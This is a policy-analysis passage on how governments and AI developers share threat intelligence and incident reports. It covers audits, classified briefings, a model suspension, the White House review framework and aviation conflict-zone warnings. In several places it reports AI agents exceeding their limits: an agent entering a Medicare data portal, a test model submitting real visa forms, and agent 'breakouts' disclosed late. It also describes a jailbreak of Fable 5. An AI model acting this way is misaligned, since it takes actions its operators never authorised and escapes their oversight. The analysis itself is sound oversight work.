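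Unclassified sharing has a poor record too. CISA launched Automated Indicator Sharing in 2016 to exchange unclassified indicators between computers at no charge to participants. A 2022 audit, DHS OIG (2022), found more participants but limited progress on the quality of the information. The inspector general's 2024 audit then found a steep fall in use. According to The Record, the auditors blamed CISA's lack of an outreach strategy for part of the fall in participation, and said sharing had dropped largely because a key federal agency had stopped contributing over security concerns. The 2025 audit brought the figures up to date:

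| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The recovery in 2024 came mostly from one company, which supplied 89 per cent of the collection open to all participants and 83 per cent of the federal one. Volume is also a poor measure of usefulness, since ten million indicators can be less useful than one telephone call to the right utility. The auditors asked 135 participants for their views, and only ten replied, all of them private organisations. Those they interviewed found the system useful, but companies that liked it may have been more willing to answer.

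The Intelligence Community OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) provides the most direct evidence on classification. Seven inspectors general reviewed information sharing in 2023 and 2024 through interviews, documents and samples of shared information. The Treasury said that the threat information it received from other agencies was typically classified, which made it much less useful. Once declassified, the information often arrived without context. The Commerce and Justice departments could not move indicators from classified sources onto the unclassified systems they needed to protect.

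The Treasury's complaint points to a weakness in both positions. Its staff could not easily use secret information, and they could do little with information that had too much removed. They lacked context, such as which organisations an attacker was targeting and whether an indicator was still current. Officials can often provide this without revealing a source.

DHS OIG found that active clearances for private-sector partners rose from 1,819 in 2023 to 1,991 in 2024, and CISA officials considered the number sufficient. The FBI authorised far fewer clearances for sharing cyber threats, 12 in 2023 and 19 in 2024, although it could also give people short-term access after an abbreviated investigation. None of the auditors compared how companies with and without cleared staff responded to the same warning. Even the Treasury OIG's *Audit of the Department of the Treasury’s Cybersecurity Information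 Sharing* (2026) covers only 2023 and 2024, before the cuts at CISA.

### Threats for which the secret is the warning

In most network intrusions, it makes sense to remove the secrets from the warning. Companies already know how to reset logins, fix software and watch for large transfers, so a warning mainly has to tell them which of these to do first and how soon. The encryption warning of December 2026 fits this pattern.

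Corrupt employees are a harder case. If an intelligence service learns that an engineer is working for a foreign government, the developer needs the engineer's name to block their access. A notice advising all developers to watch their staff would be almost useless, but the name may reveal the source if only a few people knew about the recruitment. A one-time read-in for the head of security makes sense here because it would be safer than a written notice, and the company needs only one or two people to act.

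The strongest case for clearances is biological misuse, where Hersman would begin her fusion centre. To test a model and train its filters well, a developer has to know which steps in making a weapon are difficult and which of those steps real groups are trying to learn. Publishing that information could help an attacker, but an advisory that only tells developers to be careful with questions about pathogens doesn't provide it.

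The cost-loss rule shows what the missing detail is worth. Suppose a developer could block a wide range of biology questions at a cost of $10 million in lost customers, or block only the dangerous ones for $1 million. If misuse would cost it $100 million, the broad filter is worth using only when the risk of misuse exceeds 10 per cent, and the narrow one when it exceeds 1 per cent. At a 5 per cent risk, the developer should therefore use only the narrow filter. Without the secret, it does not know how to build that filter, so it may do nothing. Here the secret makes protection cheaper, whereas in the theft case it only made the threat more credible.

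A developer may not need to hear the whole secret in order to act. In 2025 the National Nuclear Security Administration gave Anthropic a list of indicators of dangerous nuclear questions, written so that the company's technical staff were allowed to see it. Anthropic used the list to build a filter without learning the secrets behind the list.

Biology may be harder to handle this way. Students, doctors and vaccine researchers ask many of the same questions an attacker would, so someone has to decide where a useful answer becomes a dangerous one. To do that, company engineers and government biologists may need to discuss examples, some of which would be secret. A few cleared people at each developer could do this work over several months, which suits the pace of the clearance system better than a ten-day emergency does.

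### A test that could settle the question

The next time officials warn a large group of companies, they could test whether knowing the secret makes a company more likely to act. Every company would receive the same unclassified notice, with the target, the deadline and the recommended steps. Officials would also give a classified briefing on the source and the evidence to a randomly chosen half of the companies with cleared staff. After a week, they would check which companies had taken the recommended steps. No company would miss information it needed to protect itself, because the briefing would add only the source and the evidence.

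If 60 per cent of companies acted on the notice alone and 80 per cent acted after a briefing, about 80 companies in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. There are too few leading AI developers for that, so officials would have to run the test with infrastructure companies, hundreds of which they briefed in 2022. For developers, they could run exercises with invented intelligence, which would put no informant at risk. Exercises would be less convincing, because companies wouldn't have to give up a real training run.

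The White House's cyber office told GAO that the field lacked validated measures of what information sharing achieves and that developing them would probably take years, according to HSToday. That is a fair objection to measuring how many attacks a programme prevents, but it is much easier to check whether a company reset its logins by a set date.

By September 2025, CISA was holding monthly classified briefings for infrastructure companies, but GAO found that CISA had not shown how these compared with its other ways of sharing information. CISA could start by using records the government should already have to compare how quickly companies fixed a particular flaw after a classified briefing with how quickly similar companies fixed it after an unclassified notice. Companies that attend briefings may be more careful to begin with, so this would be weaker evidence than a randomized trial. But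 if the briefed companies were no faster, it would be hard to justify clearing more people just to make routine cyber warnings more persuasive.

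## What companies risk and what they need back when they report

Two-way sharing depends on companies telling governments about break-ins, dangerous capabilities and misbehaving models. A company that reports these gives officials evidence they could use against it, and most of its engineers and lawyers may be unable to read the warning it gets back. It might report anyway, because hiding an incident is risky and warnings are useful.

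### When reporting pays

Suppose a developer has found an incident it could hide. Let R be what it expects to lose by reporting, for example through fines or a suspended product, and H what it would lose if it hid the incident and officials found out. If d is the probability that they find out, and W is the value of the help and warnings the company gets in return for reporting, a company that counts only its own losses will report when:

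R − W < dH

If reporting would cost $20 million, and hiding carries a 30 per cent chance of a $50 million loss, the company expects to lose $15 million by hiding. It will keep quiet if it gets nothing back. Warnings worth $10 million would make reporting the better choice, as would a promise of leniency that cut the cost of reporting to $5 million. Governments could also raise the chance of discovery to 60 per cent, which would raise the expected loss from hiding to $30 million.

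R is hard to estimate in practice because officials have broad powers and can act without explaining why. Developers had reason to raise their estimates of R in June 2026.

### The suspension of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On Friday 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the less capable version for the public. The order also applied inside the United States, so it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not screen its users by nationality, as Just Security explains, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

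Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's side. The government's letter did not detail the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards, but said they had given it only verbal evidence. The method was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration, which turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too.

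Anthropic also pointed out that the US government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its release. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, though the company expected somebody eventually would. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding but accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law.

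The government said much less in public. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed that Commerce had sent the letter. DW reports that the government had identified potential vulnerabilities that could allow misuse. Late in June the government let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. MeriTalk reports that Anthropic had agreed to strengthen its cybersecurity safeguards and cooperate more with the government. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). Other developers cannot learn from that statement what had been wrong with the model.

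| Question | Government | Anthropic | What might have settled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could users get past Fable 5's safeguards? | Yes, in a way that could allow misuse | Yes, but only narrowly | A written demonstration that both sides could repeat |
| Did this make Fable 5 more dangerous than other models? | No public explanation | No | The same test on several companies' models |
| Did it justify cutting off every foreign national? | Yes | No | A standard agreed before the dispute |

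It is unclear whether officials were relying only on the report that Anthropic had seen. If they were, joint testing could probably have resolved the second question within days. But they may also have had secret intelligence, for instance that a foreign service was already using the method. In that case, Anthropic was judging the danger without knowing who was using the method, and a one-time read-in for its head of security could have changed its view. More information would not have settled the third question, since two people who agree about a flaw can still disagree about whether to recall the product.

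Anthropic's understanding was that someone had shared the jailbreak with the government, but it did not say who, so it is unclear whether the company suffered for its own report. The episode does suggest that cooperating before a release gives a developer little protection afterwards. The order also took the models away from Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might have helped to fix the flaw.

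A rival might respond to this case by telling officials as little as possible. Or it might conclude that good contacts in Washington are worth having, since Anthropic got its two models back after 18 days of negotiation. The decision to lift the restrictions applied only to those models, as Just Security notes, so the government could impose similar restrictions on any other.

### A testing framework that most developers cannot read

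On 4 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies met officials at the White House and agreed to a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release. The administration does not plan to publish the framework, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. Outsiders know about it only from people familiar with the meeting and from press reports.

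According to those accounts, the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. A developer may give the government such a model for up to 30 days before release, as close to launch-ready as possible. Officials from several agencies then review it. One person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that nobody had clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk".

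During the review, the model would sit in a high-security environment that logs access in detail, and the company's own employees would have limited access to it. Fewer people could steal the weights, and companies could not quietly use a powerful model internally before anyone had checked it. Many earlier proposals for AI rules had failed to address such internal use. The risk is that if a flaw were found in the second week, the engineers needed to fix it could no longer use the model freely. A sensible rule would let a few named engineers back in to make repairs.

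The time limit itself may not burden developers much. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, said that shortening the planned period from 90 days to 30 would let companies comply without delaying releases, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

Smaller developers object that they cannot read rules that may shape their market. Only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework. The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. That spares their developers a review, but customers might prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. Companies that work with open weights told Nolan they weren't sure whether they could choose to submit a model.

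The framework also gives "trusted partners" early access to the most powerful models. It was unclear to outsiders who belonged on the list of partners, and The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership as one of the hottest tickets in corporate America. Early access lets a company find and fix its weaknesses before attackers get the same model. A firm left off the list doesn't get that extra time, and it can't easily contest the decision if it doesn't know the criteria.

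Secret definitions also make reporting harder. A small developer that discovers its model can hack into power stations would want to know whether the framework now covers the model, whom to tell and what happens next. It may delay reporting if it has to guess.

### Contracts that officials can end

Developers with government customers also have to worry about section 3(b) of Trump's June security memorandum, which covers ending contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. The Council on Foreign Relations says observers largely consider the section a response to the Pentagon's legal battle over limits on how the military may use AI. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic as a supply chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*.

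One of those policies, in the White House text, is that no company should be able to disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system on which the military depends without the government's knowledge and approval. Suppose a service warns a developer on a Saturday that attackers can take control of one of its models. The developer may want to change the model that night, but if soldiers are using the same model, it first needs approval from an authorized official. One unapproved repair would hardly amount to a repeated pattern of misconduct, but a cautious lawyer would still want the approval in writing. Agencies could avoid the delay by agreeing in advance on which emergency repairs a company may make.

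The one-year exceptions for threat intelligence sharing are helpful but limited. Agency heads must report each one in writing to two of the president's assistants within 30 days. An exception allows an agency to keep a contract, but it neither requires the agency to send the company warnings nor protects what the company reports. However, nothing in section 3(b) makes an honest incident report a reason to end a contract.

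### The Medicare portal and the late email

The clearest recent case of information failing to reach a government is the email OpenAI sent Australia on 10 September 2026 about an agent that had got into a Medicare health data portal in June. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme.

There were two delays, with different remedies. OpenAI did not notice what its agent had done until August. Better monitoring might have shortened that delay, but a promise of leniency could not have, because OpenAI had to know about the incident before it could report it. It then took between 10 and 40 days to tell Australia, depending on when in August it found out. It is unclear whether the company was still establishing what happened, its lawyers were worried about admitting it, or there was some other reason. A 72-hour limit starting from the day OpenAI noticed would have brought the email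 forward by at least a week.

For most of the summer, then, Australian officials could not check what the agent had seen or close the route it had used.

OpenAI was not the only company to disclose late. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that companies disclosed a series of breakouts by AI agents in 2026 weeks or months after they happened, in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. Independent research raises the chance that outsiders discover an incident (d in the reporting rule), so it makes companies more likely to come forward even if officials do nothing.

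### What the White House task force has decided

In October Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department in May and August. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but when the copy failed to load, it found the real form on a department website and used it. Anthropic had itself reported the episode to the government. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the department did not process any of the applications and said the model had never compromised its systems.

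The company had reported itself, and its disclosure prompted the first "action" of the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force on AI, according to Gold (2026) in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. The task force declared that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to repair any harm. "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated," it warned, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. It did not specify the consequences.

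At its first formal meeting, in mid-October, the task force put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, in charge of designing a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents. On 16 October the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents that occur while companies train or test AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets out their definitions. The agencies use the term "control incident" when an AI agent, rather than somebody attacking the system, causes the trouble by taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that get around its operator's rules or security measures. They also have a category for near misses.

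These definitions should make reporting easier, since staff at different companies can now use the same name for the same event. The visa applications would probably count as a control incident. If thieves hijacked an agent, the company would have to report it as an ordinary attack, because the agencies treat an adversary's commands as instructions.

By 12 November the task force had softened its tone. CNA reports that Michael described progress on national reporting standards and that members discussed how infrastructure companies could come forward without fear of legal consequences. An administration official told Bloomberg that the task force had urged agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, and perhaps longer, because existing policies might discourage companies from sharing important information. Geller reports in *White House task force says companies deserve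 liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* that the task force encouraged regulators not to act against companies whose defences AI had overwhelmed.

That change is welcome for a bank that an AI agent breaks into, but it is less clear what the agent's developer gains. Agencies can also decline the advice, and the advice does nothing about private lawsuits. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House prefers such lawsuits to new rules as a way of keeping AI safe.

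On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force to organise criminal and civil cases involving AI. That group is also the department's main contact with the White House task force, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. On 3 December the department announced guidance on how prosecutors should judge companies' controls over AI, as STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026) reports. The department says it wants to stop foreign states and criminals from misusing AI, which would help developers. But a company's lawyers will see that its incident reports could easily pass from the office that receives them to the office that brings charges.

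A federal rule that will probably take effect in early 2027 would require companies in sixteen infrastructure sectors to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*. Most small businesses are exempt. Information technology is one of the sectors, so the rule should apply to large cloud providers and may apply to AI developers. It would cover the theft of model weights more clearly than a case like the Medicare one, where a company's own agent breaks into someone else's computers.

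### The law that protects sharing

The main federal protection for companies that share threat information is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The Act protects them from liability, including antitrust liability, when they share indicators of a cyber threat with the federal government or each other, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). It also covers defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping or surveillance rules. In the test case, the developer in A could search its own traffic for the stolen logins and send the internet addresses it found to the government and other developers.

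The Act expired at the end of September 2025. Congress has since revived it for short periods through temporary funding laws, the latest of which extends it to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). Banks, utilities and other industries have asked Congress to extend the Act's protections through 2035 in the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

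A long renewal of the Act has support in both parties, but Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for it, has blocked it. He wants an amendment that would stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. In early December negotiators were finishing the defence bill, and party leaders were considering combining it with a government funding bill, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*. It was unclear whether either bill would renew the Act.

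A lapse would not stop all sharing. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call he had not seen much change since the Act lost its long-term authorization, but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting or expanding their sharing. AI developers are more likely to be at that stage than banks, which have shared threat intelligence for years. One bill would have protected companies retroactively for the period of an earlier lapse, but a developer deciding whether to send its logs to a rival during another lapse cannot count on Congress to provide such protection later.

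The Act also predates most threats to AI models. Daniel thinks its definitions could cover much of what developers need to share, but would like Congress to add threats such as distillation attacks. The Act is harder to apply to a model's own misbehaviour, because it addresses threats to computer systems and a control incident may not involve an attacker.

Competition law is a particular worry for AI because there are so few leading developers. While the Act is in force, three rivals can exchange the addresses of suspicious computers with fairly little legal risk. But if they agree to postpone their next models until the danger has passed, they are limiting what they sell, and the Act's protection for threat indicators is unlikely to cover that. Hersman's centre would reduce the risk by pooling anonymised data itself. She also cites a 2014 policy statement by the antitrust authorities, which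 companies could still point to if the Act lapsed, but it would not bind a court in a private lawsuit.

| Protection | What it offers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 Act | Protection from liability, including under antitrust law, for sharing threat indicators | Expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress acts; may not cover a model's own misbehaviour |
| Task force's advice of November 2026 | Regulators would hold back for 12 months or longer | Agencies can ignore it, and private parties can still sue |
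| Hersman's proposed firewalls | Agencies could not use data shared with her centre to punish a company | Needs a new centre and possibly new law |
| Proposed national investigations board | Nobody would face liability based on the board's findings | Only a bill so far; others could investigate the same facts |

A House bill would set up the board in the last row as part of CISA, with no power to regulate or enforce, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. The board would investigate the causes of major cyber incidents, including those linked to AI, and recommend ways to prevent them.

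A conditional safe harbour would suit the reporting rule better than any of these. If a company reported within 72 hours, regulators and prosecutors could not use the report as evidence against it, though they could still act on evidence they found elsewhere. A company that hid the incident would get no protection. This lowers R without changing H, so silence does not become more attractive. The government would also have to supply W by telling the company what it learned from the report, at least in an unclassified summary. In the test case, a developer that reported a few strange logins would want to hear within a day whether the logins matched anything the service knew.

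### The case against cooperating in secret

Nolan quotes three critics of these arrangements from different political camps. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable rules for advanced AI, wrote of the August framework, "If only tech companies know what’s in the rulebook, it doesn’t work." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who worries more about overregulation, called it a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency to oversee advanced AI in the open.

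They share a fear that officials and companies will come to depend on each other. An office that needs a developer's reports may hesitate to embarrass it, and a developer that needs warnings may accept demands that have no basis in law. Internet Governance Project (2026) warns of groupthink and of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the officials who are supposed to oversee it. It criticizes government clearinghouses for software flaws and government review of models, but the criticism applies at least as well to secret briefings.

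Companies that receive classified warnings also gain a commercial advantage, because a developer that knows the NSA's concerns can fix its next model before rivals know there is a problem. If officials warn only the companies they know, the thieves in the test case can go to a smaller developer that nobody warned. Secrecy also affects investors. Anthropic filed for a public share offering in October, and people who buy its shares cannot take account of a threat that only its cleared staff have heard about.

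The public cannot tell whether officials are protecting it or the companies. After the June suspension, people outside the talks could not judge whether the government had overreacted to a trivial flaw or let a dangerous model back on the market after getting a few promises.

The Internet Governance Project would rather leave disclosure to the industry, under widely accepted norms. It cites the example of Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave outside organisations direct access to Mythos and similar models. Insurance Journal reports that Anthropic first limited Mythos to a handful of large technology and Wall Street companies, and added 150 organisations in June. Letting a company choose who gets access removes the risk of favouritism by officials, but the company may favour its best customers instead.

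Defenders of close cooperation reply that nobody else has the necessary knowledge. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's former chief AI officer, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can work, but that safety and public trust require collaboration with the government and others. There are good reasons to keep parts of that collaboration secret. If the list of tests that alarm officials were published, attackers would learn which abilities to look for, and a developer could more easily keep its model just below the threshold. A small group can also agree on a response overnight, and the companies in the August framework joined it voluntarily.

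These are strong reasons to protect intelligence and the contents of tests, but they do not justify hiding the rules. DHS publishes its criteria for clearing company staff without exposing any informant, and the NSA put its name to public practices for control incidents. The administration could publish who may join the framework, what officials can do with a company's report, when they may suspend a model and how a company can appeal. Congressional committees and inspectors general could review the material that has to stay secret, and publish how many companies received each warning and how long the last company waited for it. This would show whether smaller developers were routinely warned last.

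## Can an international body warn firms without seeing the evidence?

States would find it easier to join an alert body that never held their secrets. In the test case, A could keep its informant's report and give the body only a warning to pass on. But the body would then be asking developers to act on a warning that neither it nor they could check, and a state could use the body to spread a false alarm.

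Airlines have long faced a similar problem. They fly over war zones and depend on governments to tell them which weapons the warring sides have, and governments often learn this from secret sources. Since 2014, two international organisations have tried to pass such warnings on to airlines. One gave up after less than three years, and the other still issues them.

### What governments knew before flight MH17

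On 17 July 2014 a missile fired from eastern Ukraine destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 and killed all 298 people on board. The Dutch Safety Board, an independent accident investigator, identified the weapon as a Buk, a surface-to-air missile system that can hit an airliner at cruising altitude. Ukrainian forces had been fighting Russian-backed separatists in the area since April.

Ukraine probably knew the most about the danger. On 14 July its officials announced that a military transport plane had been shot down at about 6,500 metres, too high for a shoulder-fired missile. Ukraine's last notice to pilots before the MH17 crash closed part of the airspace below 9.7 kilometres, according to a government answer to the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house. MH17 was flying about 300 metres above that limit. AIN's *Dutch Safety Board Blames ICAO, States for MH17 Failures* (2015) reports that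 the Board criticised Ukraine for giving no specific warning of the risks to civil aircraft. In an announcement reprinted by the German civic education agency bpb, the Board also concluded that Ukraine had sufficient reason to close the airspace as a precaution. Malaysiakini reports that 61 airlines had continued to fly there.

In *Toezichtsrapport naar aanleiding van de crash van vlucht MH17* (2015), CTIVD, the committee that oversees the Dutch intelligence services, examined what the services had known and whether they had a duty to protect flight paths abroad. The services had no such duty, and the committee found no sign that they had known of a specific threat to airliners at cruising height. They knew that the separatists had shoulder-fired missiles. The military service had also received reports that separatists had captured a base with Buk systems in late June, but several sources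 indicated that those systems did not work.

Dutch officials had considered Ukraine and aviation together at least once. In April 2014 the national counterterrorism coordinator asked both services for an updated threat analysis on the subject. The justice minister, Blok (2017), later described the request as routine. The Dutch case therefore looks more like nobody putting a warning together than like officials withholding one. An alert body that only waits for states to send warnings would not solve that problem. Somebody also has to ask the services what their information means for the companies in danger.

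### The repository that needed the other state's consent

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets the rules for civil aviation, opened the Conflict Zone Information Repository, a public website for warnings, on 2 April 2015. Only authorised state officials could submit a warning, and ICAO showed which state had sent it (ICAO, 2015). If a state warned about another state's airspace, the other state had 72 hours to review the text and respond before ICAO posted it.

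ICAO accepted only submissions based on public sources, and it told users that it did not guarantee that their contents were accurate, complete or up to date. An airline therefore had to decide for itself whether to believe the state that had submitted the warning.

It is unclear how many warnings the repository held at its peak, but *Conflict Zones* (Jackman, 2016) gives results from searches a year after the launch. A search for Saudi Arabia returned three notices, two from Saudi Arabia and one from Germany. A search for Libya returned four, from the United States, Germany, Britain and France. Libya had issued none, although its representative chaired the group that reviewed the repository for ICAO. The group's other members included Russia, China, Britain and the United States, according to ICAO's *Strategic Objective — Safety — Emergency Response*.

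States soon objected to what others posted about them. Seventeen asked ICAO to suspend new postings about named states until it had fixed the process, according to the Russian Federation's *Анализ результатов внедрения веб-хранилища ИКАО информации о зонах конфликтов (CZIR)* (2016). They complained that some postings concerned countries with no armed conflict. Russia argued that a warning published without the consent of the state concerned violated its sovereignty, and that rivals could use unverified warnings to compete unfairly with its airlines. It also pointed out that ICAO staff entered warnings by hand during office hours, which is poorly suited to emergencies.

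Russia was not a neutral critic. In 2025 ICAO's council found that Russia had broken international air law in the downing of MH17. But Russia's worry about unfair competition was reasonable, because a country could lose traffic and fees if a warning about its airspace were false.

In June 2016 the council changed the rules so that ICAO would post one state's warning about another's airspace only if the two states did not disagree (ICAO, 2016). This effectively gave a veto to the state most likely to want the warning withheld. In March 2017 ICAO replaced the repository with a page of links to national websites, and it closed that page at the end of the year.

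People involved give different reasons for the failure. Steve Creamer, an ICAO director, said that "different political perspectives" had left the agency "unable to provide a common global assessment of risk", according to AIN's *ICAO Punts on Airspace Risk Assessment* (2017). ICAO also argued that airlines no longer needed the repository, because a survey had shown they could get enough information elsewhere. Safe Airspace's *About SafeAirspace* says more bluntly that states forced the withdrawal of warnings that hurt their political and economic interests. OPSGROUP, the association of aircraft operators that runs Safe Airspace, has a stake in this account because it launched its own database in September 2016. The explanations are compatible, since airlines had good reason to look elsewhere once states could block warnings about themselves.

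### A public bulletin from a confidential meeting

The European Union took a different approach. Its members compare intelligence in private, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) publishes a short bulletin with their conclusion. The Dutch Safety Board's *Flying over conflict zones* (2019) describes the process:

1. European Commission officials meet airline associations to hear their concerns.
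2. National representatives meet the Commission and the EU's intelligence analysis centre every three months. They assess each conflict zone using information from their intelligence services. No airline attends.
3. If they rate the risk at medium or high altitude as high, EASA drafts a Conflict Zone Information Bulletin.
4. National aviation authorities, the Commission and two airline associations check the draft.
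5. EASA publishes the bulletin on its website, where any airline in the world can read it.
6. The bulletin lasts six months. If the danger may continue, officials assess it again before the bulletin expires.

A bulletin is advice, and EASA has no power to ban flights. In April 2018, EASA rated the risk to aircraft flying below 25,000 feet over part of Mali as high, because terrorist groups there had anti-aircraft weapons. It told airlines to take this into account in their own risk assessments, but did not say which service had found the weapons or how. American regulators had warned their airlines about the whole of Mali two months earlier. The Board notes that states' warnings can differ because they have different information or different relations with the parties to a conflict.

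The Board does not say how many bulletins were issued, but the numbering suggests there were not many. A bulletin on Somalia that EASA revised in April 2018 was numbered 2017-05R2, which would make it the second revision of the fifth bulletin in the 2017 series. EASA's advice is still in use. Safe Airspace's *Sudan Level One* (2026), an entry from October, cites EASA's advice to stay out of Sudanese airspace.

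A meeting every three months is too slow for a sudden danger, so EASA can ask for a special assessment or, if there is no time for one, send a draft to the national authorities with the Commission's approval. It can also send them a rapid alert, as it did in April 2018 when it expected air strikes on Syria. National authorities pass these alerts to their own airlines, so a carrier outside Europe may receive them later or not at all.

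### How Dutch services brief airlines

The Dutch government added private briefings to the European bulletins. In June 2016 it signed an agreement with KLM, TUIfly and Corendon Dutch Airlines to set up an expert group. In this group, the airlines discuss non-public threat information with officials from both intelligence services, the counterterrorism coordinator's office and the ministries. The group met nine times in the year to June 2018, on a schedule that matched the European meetings. In an emergency, officials can telephone or email the airlines if the information's classification allows it. The civilian intelligence service also has a contact who takes the airlines' questions.

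In a 2017 review, the airlines said they received useful, high-quality information and used it in their risk assessments. They also wanted more explanation of weapon systems, a request about how to interpret a warning rather than where it came from. For example, an airline that knows a weapon's range can decide whether flying higher would be enough.

A survey by the Board also found improvement elsewhere, though only 36 airlines and 12 states replied. Twenty-five airlines said they had more threat information than before MH17, and 20 said the information was better. Twenty-nine had access to information from their own country's intelligence services. But only five of the 12 states gave threat information to foreign airlines. Airlines also complained that bulletins rarely gave the reasoning behind the advice, and that news of sudden changes still came through informal contacts.

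### Flight 752

On 8 January 2020, Iranian forces shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 shortly after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Hours earlier, Iran had fired missiles at bases in Iraq used by American troops, and its air defences were on alert for retaliation. Iran knew more about the danger than anyone else, but it kept its airspace open.

According to the Dutch Safety Board's *Safe flight routes*, no country advised its airlines to avoid flying over Iran as the tension rose. The American regulator barred American airlines from Iranian airspace in the last few hours, after the missile attack, but the ban did not apply to a Ukrainian carrier. Airlines had judged a missile strike on an airliner unlikely and given too little weight to how catastrophic it would be.

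The Board concluded that governments were still taking too long to collect information, assess it and publish advice when a conflict escalated, and it recommended a faster European process. It also noted that the Dutch government still only informed its airlines and had no legal power to forbid them to enter a dangerous area. The European system therefore has a reasonable record on wars that last for years but a poor one on sudden crises, which a ten-day plot against AI developers would more closely resemble.

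### What made the warnings usable

No study has isolated which features of a warning lead airlines to act, but the differences between the two systems suggest what an alert body should copy.

EASA can give airlines a recommendation because national officials have already weighed the evidence. An airline does not have to work out whether a captured missile battery endangers a flight at 33,000 feet. This saves time, but airlines still ask for the reasoning.

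EASA also puts its own name on the bulletin and does not reveal which state supplied the intelligence, whereas ICAO named the submitting state and disclaimed responsibility for the contents.

An expiry date forces officials to check whether the danger remains. It also keeps old warnings from making new ones harder to notice, which is a problem in aviation. Flight crews often receive several pages of notices for one route, and those about conflict zones have no special format.

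Finally, EASA lets every airline read the same bulletin at the same time. Governments have a selfish reason to agree, because their citizens also fly with foreign airlines. Equal access also protects smaller carriers, which often lack a large airline's contacts.

### An illustrative alert

The following alert is hypothetical, and no existing body works this way. In this example, countries A, B and C have agreed in advance to let an alert body contact developers on their territory, and the body holds no classified material.

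Country A sends the international body a one-page form with the targets, the method, the period of danger, a confidence grade and the recommended steps. It doesn't send the informant's report, but it shows a Secret version to country B's intelligence service because the two countries have a security agreement. B then tells the body whether the form is a fair summary. Country C submits no intelligence and has no veto. Its only contribution is the name and telephone number of its developer's head of security, which it supplied before the emergency.

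The body can check several things without seeing a secret. It can call A back on a known number to make sure the form is genuine. It can compare the recommended steps with a published list of safe measures, so that nobody can use an alert to make developers install software or hand over passwords. It can look for the same threat in its own records, such as reports of odd logins from other developers. It then sends this text to the heads of security at all three developers:

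> **Alert 7, issued 1 March at 16:00 UTC, expires on 15 March.** Thieves may have working staff logins and may try to copy your model weights before this alert expires. **Confidence is moderate.** A member state puts the chance of an attempt between 10 and 40 per cent. A second member state has read the underlying report and considers this a fair summary. We have not seen the report. **Within 12 hours**, allow only the accounts you need this week to copy weights. **Within 24 hours**, search the past 30 days of logins to the systems that hold the weights for unfamiliar addresses, and tell us what you find. **Within five days**, reset the logins of everyone who can reach the weights. Spread the resets out and treat them as routine maintenance. Share this alert only with staff who need it. To check that it is genuine, call the number you already have for us.

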